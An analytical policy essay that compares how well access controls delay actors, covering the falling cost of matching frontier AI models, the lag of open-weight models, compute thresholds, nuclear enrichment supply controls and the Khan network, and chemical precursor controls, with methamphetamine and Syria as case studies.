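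Ho and colleagues found that capability rose on average by 0.168 points each time computation grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). The most capable models had improved faster than their growth in computation could explain, and Ho and colleagues credited the remaining 0.297 points a year to better methods. Getting the same yearly gain from computation alone would take about six times as much of it (0.297 / 0.168 ≈ 1.77, and e^1.77 ≈ 6).

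The estimate is based on only three families, which give different results, so the plausible range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the most efficient methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, used a more direct method. For each level of capability, it took the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with less computation than any earlier model, and fitted a trend line to them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level fell by a median factor of 16 a year across the levels, and by a weighted average factor of 60. The author chose the weights by judgment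 and expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

MIRI's measure is more relevant to access because it tracks the least training computation needed to match an existing model. But each line passes through only a few models, so one unusual pair can distort it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. Extending that rate to a full year would imply a 244-million-fold improvement in efficiency.

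Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of between threefold and fourfold a year, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Epoch's newsletter estimates about tenfold, counting all stages of training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. It presents this as a rough figure that could easily change.

The delay depends on the logarithm of g, so it is less uncertain than g. Across Epoch's interval, the actor with $10 million waits between 1.2 and 6.6 years, and quadrupling its costs adds between four months and two years. To delay such an actor by a decade, a government would have to raise the actor's costs by much more than a factor of four, even if the slowest of these rates is right.

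Some of the improvement in efficiency may depend on scale. Epoch describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at thirty times that scale. If many improvements work like this, they help large developers most, and individuals will catch up more slowly than an average rate suggests. However, these experiments were tiny by modern standards, and Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test whether this holds for large models.

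Better training data probably explains much of the rest. Some of that data comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original's capabilities for 3 per cent of the training computation. These savings depend on someone having already trained the larger model, so a follower without access to the leaders' models would probably see its costs fall more slowly.

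All these estimates concern training. The price of using a model with a given level of performance also falls, by a factor of five to ten each year according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). That decline reflects cheaper hardware and competition between sellers as well as better software.

### How long before anyone can download it

Most people who want a capable AI model will never train one. They can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so the delay that matters for them is how long it takes someone to publish a model that is good enough.

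Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* compiles several measurements of this lag. Epoch's main measure is its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests using the method that Ho and colleagues developed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the lag for hacking. The table gives the main results.

| Comparison with the best closed models | Date of result | Lag |
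|---|---|---|
| General capability, average (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking, models released January to September 2025 (AISI) | 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, short tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Hacking, long attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
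| Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch's own index (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's short tasks test separate skills, such as finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it. The network attacks require a model to plan and carry out a whole operation. One has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open-weight model in the July tests, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did relatively worse on these attacks. AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks and no one defends them.

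Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the October figure for hacking does not necessarily mean that open models fell further behind after July. But AISI had warned that its result might not last. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.3, the model in Epoch's October comparison, came out in August. A lag of six or seven months puts it level with closed models from early 2026, so it had apparently not yet matched the April jump.

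Open models have lagged closed ones by longer in the past. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. After OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model in September 2024, a capable open one followed within four months, although it did not fully catch up.

Public tests may also make trailing models look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers can tune their models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from how outside companies run open models for private tests, which can make the models perform worse.

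A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much better the best model is. In June 2026, yaroslavvb calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) that GLM-5.2 had reached a level closed models first reached 3.4 months earlier. But it scored 51 on the index he used, while the best closed model scored 60. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest American models. The lag is more useful to someone worried about a fixed capability, because it gives the date when that capability becomes available, but the difference in scores matters more for competition between states.

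An attacker does not need the best AI model to turn a published security fix into a working attack. Software companies often publish the code of a fix before their users receive the update. In Epoch's results for October 2026, GLM-5.3, a model behind the frontier, used published fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

Running such models takes little hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch cautioned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests. The finding applies to running a model that somebody else has trained, not to training one.

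Published models can therefore make the wait shorter than the formula predicts. At g = 6, the actor with $10 million has to wait 2.6 years to train its own copy of a billion-dollar model, but it may be able to download a comparable one within a year. A chip control can delay that download only by slowing the developers who publish models. In 2026 many of the leading developers that did so, including Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, were Chinese companies, which the American export controls target.

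### Thresholds on training computation

A government could require developers to report or license any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computation. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models. According to Pilz and colleagues, GPT-4 was the first model whose training exceeded 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 2.1 × 10^25 operations and gives the original version a capability score of 126. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scores 148, and its training took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations. A rule set at 10^25 operations would therefore cover GPT-4 but miss Kimi K2.5, which is far more capable.

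Lowering the threshold each year would deal with this, but it would also cover more and more developers. At g = 6, a government that wanted to keep covering models as capable as GPT-4 would have to lower the threshold by a factor of 216 in three years.

Developers can also improve a model's performance after they have trained it. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so their performance depends partly on how much computation the user pays for. Epoch's newsletter cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved efficiency about tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. A threshold on training computation does not count this later computation.

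This computation can be cheap. In AISI's network attacks, a run with GLM-5.2 that used the full allowance of 100 million tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) cost an estimated $46. But more computation does not make up for every weakness. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger closed model for the first 11 of the 32 steps and then got stuck.

Further training of an existing model causes a similar difficulty. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from later training. A rule that applied only to the initial training run would treat the two as the same model. A better rule would count all the computation that went into a model, including work by other companies, but officials would then need records from everyone who had modified it.

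Spreading training over many sites weakens enforcement in another way. If a developer divided a 25-megawatt cluster like Amazon's among fifty buildings, each would need only about half a megawatt and would be much harder to spot by satellite. The developer would still be breaking a rule about total computation, but inspectors would be less likely to notice.

Splitting up the work is less efficient, because distant sites exchange data more slowly than chips in the same building. If it doubled the computation a developer needed, the extra delay under the formula would be less than five months at g = 6. A developer that wanted to hide might well accept that delay.

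Access to chips still limits how widely somebody can use a model, even when it no longer limits who can have one. Pilz and colleagues point out that a developer's computing power determines how many copies of a model it can run at once. A government that restricts a rival's access to chips might therefore prevent that rival from running millions of automated workers or hackers.

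## Uranium, plutonium and enrichment machines

*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) calls producing fissile material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A state can make plutonium in a reactor and separate it from the used fuel, or it can enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235. That share is under 1 per cent in natural uranium, 3 to 5 per cent in the fuel of most power stations and around 90 per cent in a typical bomb.

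Making enriched uranium or plutonium takes an industrial plant, which outsiders can look for. The rest of a weapon takes skill and materials that many industries use. Governments have therefore concentrated on fissile material. Inspectors count it, and exporting states restrict the equipment that produces it. Counting works fairly well at plants the inspectors know about. Restricting equipment has become harder since the 1960s because an enrichment plant no longer has to be large.

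### Counting the material

Members of the NPT without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and let its inspectors check the declarations. Each plant keeps accounts. The inspectors weigh containers, analyse samples and compare the results with the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

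If the answer is well above zero, somebody may have taken material, or somebody may have measured it badly.

The IAEA uses a "significant quantity" to decide how big a gap matters. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces the agency's definition, which is roughly the amount of material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. For uranium, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 if the material is highly enriched (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) and 75 kilograms if it is less enriched. These amounts allow for losses in manufacture. The Center's paper and other critiques argue that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are too high to be technically defensible. If they are right, inspectors could meet the agency's standard and still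 miss the loss of enough material for a weapon.

Accounting is easiest where the material comes in separate items, such as fuel rods, which an inspector can number and seal. It is much less precise where the material is a liquid, gas or powder. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent. The uncertainty is then 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras and seals, which can show that somebody has moved material even when the measurements are too imprecise to detect a loss.

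Wood and colleagues stress that inspections, known as safeguards, are meant to detect a violation early enough for other governments to stop it. Inspectors do not guard the material. Safeguards can fail if a state makes bomb material faster than governments can respond, or makes it in a plant that nobody else knows about.

### Licensing the equipment

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device whose plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they will sell and under what conditions. Their first list covered equipment designed specifically for nuclear use. In 1992 they added a list of dual-use goods, such as precision machine tools. The dual-use guidelines, which the IAEA publishes, apply to goods that could make a major contribution to a nuclear explosive,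 to nuclear work outside safeguards or to nuclear terrorism.

Such lists depend on cooperation between exporters. *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, noted that very few of the technologies a weapons programme needs were produced only in the United States. Members of the suppliers' group therefore tell each other when they refuse a licence, so that the buyer cannot simply order the same item from another member.

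Licensing also helps inspectors, because export records can expose a programme that an export ban would not have stopped. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that many states have accepted, governments report their exports of nuclear technology to the IAEA. According to King's College London, the agency can then check whether the importing country has declared the purchase and ask questions if it has not.

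### How enrichment plants shrank

The United States built a vast plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War to enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion. The process pumps uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, each of which separates the isotopes very slightly. A gas centrifuge separates the isotopes by spinning the gas in a tube, so that the heavier isotope moves towards the wall.

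*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a comparison of the Oak Ridge plant with a centrifuge plant by R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer and former State Department adviser. At its wartime peak, the Oak Ridge plant employed some 12,000 people. It covered 44 acres under one roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Kemp writes that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. He estimated in 2014 that such a plant might cost as little as $20 million.

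The comparison is slightly unfair, because Oak Ridge was built to supply an arsenal and Kemp's small plant makes enough uranium for one bomb a year. But nobody could have built a small, cheap version of Oak Ridge. *Market Power in Uranium Enrichment* explains that gaseous diffusion had strong increasing returns to scale, so small plants were disproportionately expensive, which kept states without nuclear weapons from considering enrichment. Centrifuges let the new entrants it describes compete using much smaller plants and a fraction of the electricity.

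Small plants are also hard to find. Wood and colleagues calculate that a centrifuge plant uses about as much power per square metre as a restaurant, roughly a sixtieth as much as a diffusion plant, and that it can fit in a building that looks like any other factory. So little gas leaks out that instruments cannot detect it from more than a few kilometres away. Inspectors therefore need to know roughly where to look.

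Even if inspectors know about an enrichment plant, its owner can begin turning reactor fuel into bomb material within days, possibly before other governments have agreed on a response. Wood and colleagues add that a plant big enough to fuel one commercial reactor could produce material for dozens of weapons a year. Buying fuel abroad is usually cheaper, but even if home enrichment cost three times the market price, nuclear electricity would cost less than 10 per cent more. Whatever its real motive, a government can reasonably say that this small extra cost is worth paying for a secure fuel supply.

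The cost of matching a given AI system falls every year, whereas most of the fall in the cost of enrichment came from one change of method. Since then, the requirements for enrichment have hardly changed, while more countries have become able to meet them. Kemp, quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), says that the technologies needed for a bomb "have remained static" while states' own abilities have steadily grown.

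Laser enrichment could make plants smaller still. GE Hitachi, a nuclear company, boasted that a plant using its laser process would be smaller than a centrifuge plant and use less energy. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* asks whether the company could keep the details secret for decades, and whether other states would develop laser enrichment anyway.

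### What American officials expected

The United States began denying centrifuges to other countries before anybody had shown that they worked well. In 1954 Brazil tried to buy three from a firm in occupied West Germany. The three machines would have needed many years to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, but the State Department judged the sale contrary to American interests and the occupation authorities refused it (Burr 2015, *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*). In 1960 and 1961 the American, British, Dutch and West German governments agreed to classify their centrifuge research. John McCone, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that this would work but thought it "worth trying".

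The Commission had reason to worry. One of its officials estimated in 1960 that 20 to 30 other countries had the skills to develop centrifuges. Its staff also considered centrifuges a slightly more attractive route to a bomb than plutonium, because reactors needed more labour and specialised equipment and were hard to hide.

The same year, the Union Carbide Nuclear Company, which ran Oak Ridge for the government, estimated how long different countries would need to produce highly enriched uranium with centrifuges. It revised the estimates in 1964. Both sets of estimates appear in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

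| Type of country | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, without knowledge of American work | 1964 estimate, with knowledge of American work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | Germany, Sweden | About 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate | Israel, Brazil | About 6.5 years | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Non-industrial | Cuba, Egypt | About 8 years, with help from a highly industrial country | Could not do it alone | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

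The 1964 figures suggest that withholding American know-how would delay an industrial country by roughly three years and an intermediate country by roughly two. Only non-industrial countries would fail without help, and they would succeed with it. Engineers made these forecasts before any country had used centrifuges to build a bomb.

The Commission also paid Union Carbide to try the job. According to Kemp, a team of at most 15 people mastered the machine within 15 months, learned to make every component themselves and ran a group of linked centrifuges. In 1960 Union Carbide had reported no sign that anyone had successfully linked even two, so the trial removed a large uncertainty about whether centrifuges could be linked.

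The trial is weaker evidence of what a poor country could do, because the team worked for an experienced nuclear contractor in the world's leading industrial economy and started from a Soviet design that the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe had already reproduced in Virginia. The team also had to show only that the machines worked, whereas Union Carbide's estimates of five years or more included the time needed to produce bomb material.

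### Khan's network

In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, was working in the Netherlands for Urenco, the enrichment consortium that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up. After India's nuclear test he copied Urenco's centrifuge designs and took them home. He still needed equipment, much of which Pakistan bought from companies abroad. The National Security Archive says the American and allied effort to stop Pakistan's programme was half-hearted because Cold War priorities came first.

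Albright, a physicist who has tracked many such purchases, reports in *Preventing Illegal Exports* (2001) that Khan said his foreign intermediaries charged a commission of 15 to 25 per cent.

In the earlier formula, the controls multiplied the price of those goods by only about 1.2. The delay was probably a bigger burden on Pakistan than the higher prices, since its engineers had to find sellers and assemble a plant from parts instead of ordering a complete one.

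Khan then became a supplier himself. From the late 1980s he sold old Pakistani parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya, and his technology also reached North Korea. Iraq turned him down for fear of a trap. The Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb* reports that in early 2004 he admitted running a smuggling ring that had supplied at least three countries. The exporters' agreement to withhold centrifuges became much less effective once a seller outside the agreement offered them.

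Khan's customers had very different results. Libya never got a plant working, and Britain and the United States persuaded Muammar Gaddafi to give up the equipment. Iran received its first drawings and components in 1987 but did not test a complete group of 164 linked machines until April 2006. Those 19 years include a suspension and a long period of secrecy, and historians dispute how much Khan's help sped Iran up. Still, Iran took far longer to get from buying a design to running a plant than one would expect from the 15 months at Union Carbide.

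### Iraq goes around the list

Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium in 1981, the year Israel bombed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor. The programme relied mainly on electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to sort isotopes. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and then abandoned it as wasteful. It had also published much of the research, and exporting countries did not control most of the equipment, because hardly anyone expected a state to revive such an inefficient process. Inspectors learned the scale of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had not yet produced enough material for a bomb.

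This was a clear case of substitution. A supplier list restricts the routes its drafters think likely, and a government willing to waste money can take another. But the inefficient route delayed Iraq by years, and the war came before Iraq had finished.

In 1987 Iraq added a centrifuge programme, which depended heavily on foreigners. Albright reports that its managers realised early on that they could not make the parts of a modern Western centrifuge accurately enough. Some sellers had strong financial reasons to help. One German firm, with seven employees and annual sales that had been about one million marks, won an Iraqi contract worth 27.4 million marks for missile-related machines and later agreed to supply a machine for the centrifuge programme. With the help of several disaffected German engineers, Iraq tested a modified version of an old Urenco design shortly before the 1991 Gulf War,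 less than four years after the programme began.

Controls had some effect even when sellers were willing to evade them. German companies offered Iraq a metalworking plant costing about $120 million. Iraq wanted it for shaping bomb components but declined after its negotiator reported that the companies had seen through the cover story, which suggests that fear of exposure can stop a purchase that no official has blocked. However, Albright also found that Western governments closed particular loopholes only after a scandal, and that companies soon became lax again.

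### Kemp's case against supply controls

Kemp (2014) claims in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly every state can now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that exporters could withhold.

Kemp's evidence is the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with formerly secret American and British government studies. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports that thirteen of the twenty managed without outside help. Nextgov gives a different count from the same article, reporting that fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, which Kemp thought many or most developing countries could match.

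Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the change came in the 1970s and 1980s, when ordinary manufacturing caught up with what a centrifuge requires. He said the remaining difficulty is running a research and development programme. In his view, Libya and possibly Iraq were held back by their own political and bureaucratic institutions, though he accepted that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse.

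Kemp would keep the controls because they force a state to develop its own machines and spend time fixing them, and they limit access to high-performance centrifuges and to other routes to a bomb. But he wants governments to do more about the reasons states seek nuclear weapons, including threats to their security and the status the weapons confer.

Albright appears to contradict Kemp directly, writing that few states seeking nuclear weapons have managed without outside help. Part of the disagreement comes from which countries they count. Kemp includes Italy and Sweden, industrialised countries that never built a bomb, while Albright writes about states that were pursuing one and were often poorer and in a hurry.

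Albright and Kemp are also discussing different machines. Iraq could not make the parts of a modern Western centrifuge, whereas Kemp's claim is about a simpler and less productive one. Nor does buying parts abroad prove that a state could not have made them. Iraq's managers wanted results quickly, and buying was quicker. Albright's cases are good evidence that foreign suppliers save time, but weaker evidence that a state without suppliers would fail.

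The Office of Technology Assessment had taken a position between the two in 1994. It accepted that export controls could not completely block the spread of weapons, but argued that they make a programme more expensive and difficult, and so allow time for other measures. It did not say how much time, and called the benefits hard to measure. By Union Carbide's estimates, the delay would be two or three years for a country with some industry. Kemp could accept most of this, but he objects that governments rely on the delay as though it were a barrier.

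### Why so few states have the bomb

Nine states have nuclear weapons, out of more than 190. If so many others could build centrifuges, the small number might seem to prove that controls work after all. It cannot prove that by itself, because the number of nuclear states depends on two things:

nuclear states = states that seriously want the bomb × share of those that succeed

Knowing that nine states have acquired the bomb is not enough to judge how well controls worked, because that also depends on how many states wanted it. Controls would have stopped hardly anyone if ten states had wanted the bomb, but might have stopped most of them if ninety had.

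In 2012 the political scientist Jacques Hymans counted seven dedicated nuclear weapons programmes that began before 1970, all of which succeeded, and ten that began later, of which only three had. The successful programmes also took longer, with the average rising from about seven years to about seventeen. This is surprising if the technology was getting easier. Suppliers tightened their controls in the same period, but Hymans mostly blames bad management, especially by rulers who interfered with their scientists and promoted people for loyalty.

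His explanation fits Kemp's two exceptions. It also suggests that controls hold back the worst-run programmes most, because a competent team that cannot buy a part will design a replacement, while a badly run one may lose years over it. We cannot tell from Hymans's figures how those worst-run programmes would have done with free access to foreign equipment.

Counting attempts also misses any governments that never started because they expected trouble. Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, argued in 2014 that American sanctions have worked mainly through this kind of deterrence. From the late 1970s, US law made the threat of sanctions credible, and states that depended on the United States for trade or protection had the most to lose. Those that went ahead anyway were the ones sanctions could hurt least, so sanctions look like a failure if one studies only the countries they were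 imposed on. Miller supported the argument with a statistical analysis covering 1950 to 2000 and with the histories of South Korea and Taiwan, which both gave up weapons programmes under American pressure.

The threat Miller describes works by making states less willing to seek nuclear weapons, but it depends partly on the system of supply controls. The United States cannot punish a programme it has not noticed, and suspicious equipment orders are one way to detect such a programme.

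The clearest evidence that demand matters comes from countries such as Italy and Sweden, which developed centrifuges but built no bombs. A shortage of equipment cannot explain their restraint. Kemp suggests that such states value their economic and security ties more than a weapon they do not urgently need, and that many are content to know they could build one. Australia may be another case. Broinowski's *Australian nuclear weapons* describes how politicians, officers and officials there pressed for a bomb for more than three decades without success.

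Jenkins credits the NPT with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Writing in 2014, he counted only nine states known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining the treaty, and wrote that all but Iraq and Syria had chosen or been persuaded to stop well short of a weapon. His count must leave out North Korea, which joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Even with North Korea added, few members cheated. But states that did not want nuclear weapons were the most likely to join and stay, so the low number is partly due to which states signed.

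McGoldrick concludes in *Nuclear Trade Controls* that the view stressing motives and the view stressing capabilities both have merit. One reason is that motives vary in strength. Kemp's evidence concerns determined states, which will accept delay and the risk of exposure. A government with only a mild interest might drop the idea if it had to spend eight years and risk a scandal, and it would then not appear in a count of past programmes.

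Terrorist groups would struggle to build such a plant, mainly because of the time it takes. A rich group might be able to afford the $20 million, but Union Carbide's shortest estimate was five years for an industrial country, and few groups could keep a team of engineers and a factory undisturbed for that long. Guarding existing stocks of fissile material therefore remains worthwhile even if Kemp is right about states.

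### Iran and the use of force

Iran was beyond the reach of supplier controls long before anybody bombed its enrichment plants, because it was making its own centrifuges by the mid-2000s. It had about 19,000 by 2014. Under a 2015 agreement, it cut the number it was running to about 5,000, limited its enrichment to reactor grade and accepted closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018. Iran then expanded its programme again, and from 2021 it enriched some uranium to 60 per cent.

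By June 2025, according to the IAEA, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. This contained roughly 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, although Iran would have had to enrich it further for a typical bomb. On 12 June the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day. On 22 June American aircraft bombed the enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow, and an American submarine fired cruise missiles at the nuclear complex at Isfahan.

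Those who ordered the strikes had evidently decided that controls, inspections and sanctions were no longer enough. These measures may still have helped delay an Iranian bomb, since Iran had not built one in the 38 years after it acquired its first centrifuge drawings. But American intelligence agencies had said in March 2025 that they did not believe Iran was building a bomb, so some unknown part of the delay was Iran's own choice.

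The bombing wrecked buildings and machines, but it also weakened inspection. Before the attack, inspectors had been able to weigh Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Iran then restricted their access, and at the end of 2025 the IAEA still could not verify where that uranium was or how much of it had survived.

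## Chemical precursors and synthetic DNA: controls aimed at small groups

Many thousands of people have a lawful reason to buy solvents, fertiliser or synthetic DNA, while hardly anyone has one to buy a centrifuge for enriching uranium. The dangerous buyer may also be a single individual. Inspectors cannot visit every customer, so governments mostly ask sellers to spot dangerous buyers, or forbid sales to whole classes of people.

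Chemical and biological attacks are rare, so it is hard to measure whether such rules stop terrorists. Illegal drug makers are much more common. They also divert their ingredients from lawful trade, and shortages show up in prices, arrests and hospital records. The best evidence on controlling precursors, the chemicals used to make a drug or a weapon, therefore comes from methamphetamine.

### The DEA closes two suppliers

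The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) reported in 1994 that methamphetamine was the controlled drug Americans most often made in secret laboratories. Many producers relied on ephedrine, a decongestant. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* explains that such ingredients are cheap and easy to find because drug companies use them widely in lawful medicines.

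Federal law had exempted distributors of products containing only ephedrine from keeping and reporting sales records. Congress ended the exemption and let the DEA revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. In May 1995 the agency shut down two suppliers that had apparently provided more than half the precursors for the country's methamphetamine.

In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) treated the closures as a natural experiment. Economists usually struggle to tell whether a drug's price has changed because of supply or demand. But Dobkin and Nicosia knew when a large part of the supply had disappeared, so they could follow Californian records through the months before and after.

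| Measure | Change after the closures | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90 to 20 per cent | Close to its old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50 per cent | Close to their old level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell by 35 per cent | Close to their old level within 18 months |
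| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50 per cent | Close to their old level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55 per cent. Prices rose while use fell, which is what a shortage would produce. If people had lost interest in the drug, its price should have dropped.

The shortage ended although the law stayed in force. Producers found other sources, including pseudoephedrine, a related decongestant that the new rules barely restricted. The earlier formula for delay used a constant, k, for the factor by which a control multiplies an actor's costs. For methamphetamine buyers, however, k was about 3 in mid-1995 and back to 1 within four months.

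Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* summarises an *Oregonian* investigation that found a second interruption in 1998–99 and reported that crime and addiction fell both times. However, Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime in 1995, and their finding deserves more weight because crime was falling across the United States in the 1990s anyway. Still, the second interruption suggests that the authorities could repeat the shock, and the DEA was spending only $20 million a year on tracking these chemicals.

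### Fewer laboratories, but no less methamphetamine

In the mid-2000s many American states placed standing restrictions on shop sales of cold medicines that contain pseudoephedrine. Because the states acted at different times, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) could compare those that had a law with those that had not yet passed one. It found that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 per cent, but found no evidence of a matching fall in consumption.

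Congress passed a national version in March 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Methamphetamine*. It required shops to keep the medicines behind the counter, limit how much each customer bought and record the sales.

Imports probably explain why consumption held up. The U.S. Department of Justice had linked the growing availability of crystal methamphetamine to Mexican trafficking groups, which were underselling their Asian rivals. When Mexico restricted the same ingredients later in the decade, large producers there switched to a process that did not need them. *Changes in Stimulant Use Over Time* reports that DEA seizures in Pennsylvania rose by 1,500 per cent between 2008 and 2023, and that increased trafficking lowered prices and raised potency. Seizures depend partly on how hard the police look, but falling prices do not suggest a shortage.

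The state laws still helped people living next to home laboratories, which can catch fire and leave toxic waste. The laws did little to reduce drug use because users do not care where the drug comes from.

Cartels export drugs in bulk but not nerve agents, so an attacker who cannot buy the ingredients for a chemical weapon has no obvious import to turn to. But an attacker may need only one batch, while a drug maker needs fresh supplies all the time. A shortage of a few months kept many people out of hospital in 1995. A similar shortage would only delay an attack by a patient buyer, unless the police found him in the meantime.

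### Sorting chemicals by their peaceful uses

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its members to make or keep any toxic chemical as a weapon. Its three lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what factories must declare and what inspectors check. Diplomats sorted the chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much ordinary industry needs them.

| Schedule | Peaceful use | Main restrictions |
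|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none (includes the nerve agents sarin and VX) | A state may hold one tonne at most, for research, medicine or protection against chemical weapons |
| 2 | Some, in modest quantities | Larger producers and users declare their work and accept inspections; members may not trade with non-members |
| 3 | Large-scale (includes phosgene, a First World War gas that now goes into plastics) | Large producers declare their output and accept inspections; exports to non-members require a certificate of use |

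The Australia Group, an informal club of exporting countries, covers trade. It began meeting in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and investigators had traced some of the ingredients to ordinary commercial suppliers. Its more than forty members require export licences for a common list of precursors and for equipment such as corrosion-resistant reaction vessels. Like members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, they tell each other about the licences they refuse.

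This sorting keeps the burden on industry fairly low, but it leaves the most widely traded chemicals under the lightest control. The treaty's declaration thresholds are also better at detecting arsenals than small groups. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, bought chemicals through front companies and released sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Japan passed a law against private production of sarin only after the attack. A treaty between governments does little to stop such a group until each government turns it into criminal law and somebody checks domestic sales.

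Syria is an example of how the lists worked against a government. Britain acknowledged in 2014 that chemicals its companies exported in the 1980s were probably used to make Syrian nerve agents. Exporting countries tightened their licensing after those sales, but Syria already had a weapons programme by then. In August 2013 sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks, under threat of American air strikes, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries shipped out and destroyed.

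Syria's declaration under the Chemical Weapons Convention was incomplete. Sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. They also blamed government forces for chlorine attacks. The convention forbids using chlorine as a weapon, but none of its three schedules lists the chemical, because waterworks and factories need it. No export control list could realistically have kept chlorine out of Syria.

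Sellers also evaded the rules. In 2019 a Belgian court convicted three companies of shipping chemicals to Syria without the necessary licences between 2014 and 2016. Removing 1,300 tonnes from Syria's stockpile was still a large achievement, but it owed more to a threat of force and a weapons treaty than to export licensing. We can't tell from this history how much bigger the stockpile would have been without licensing.

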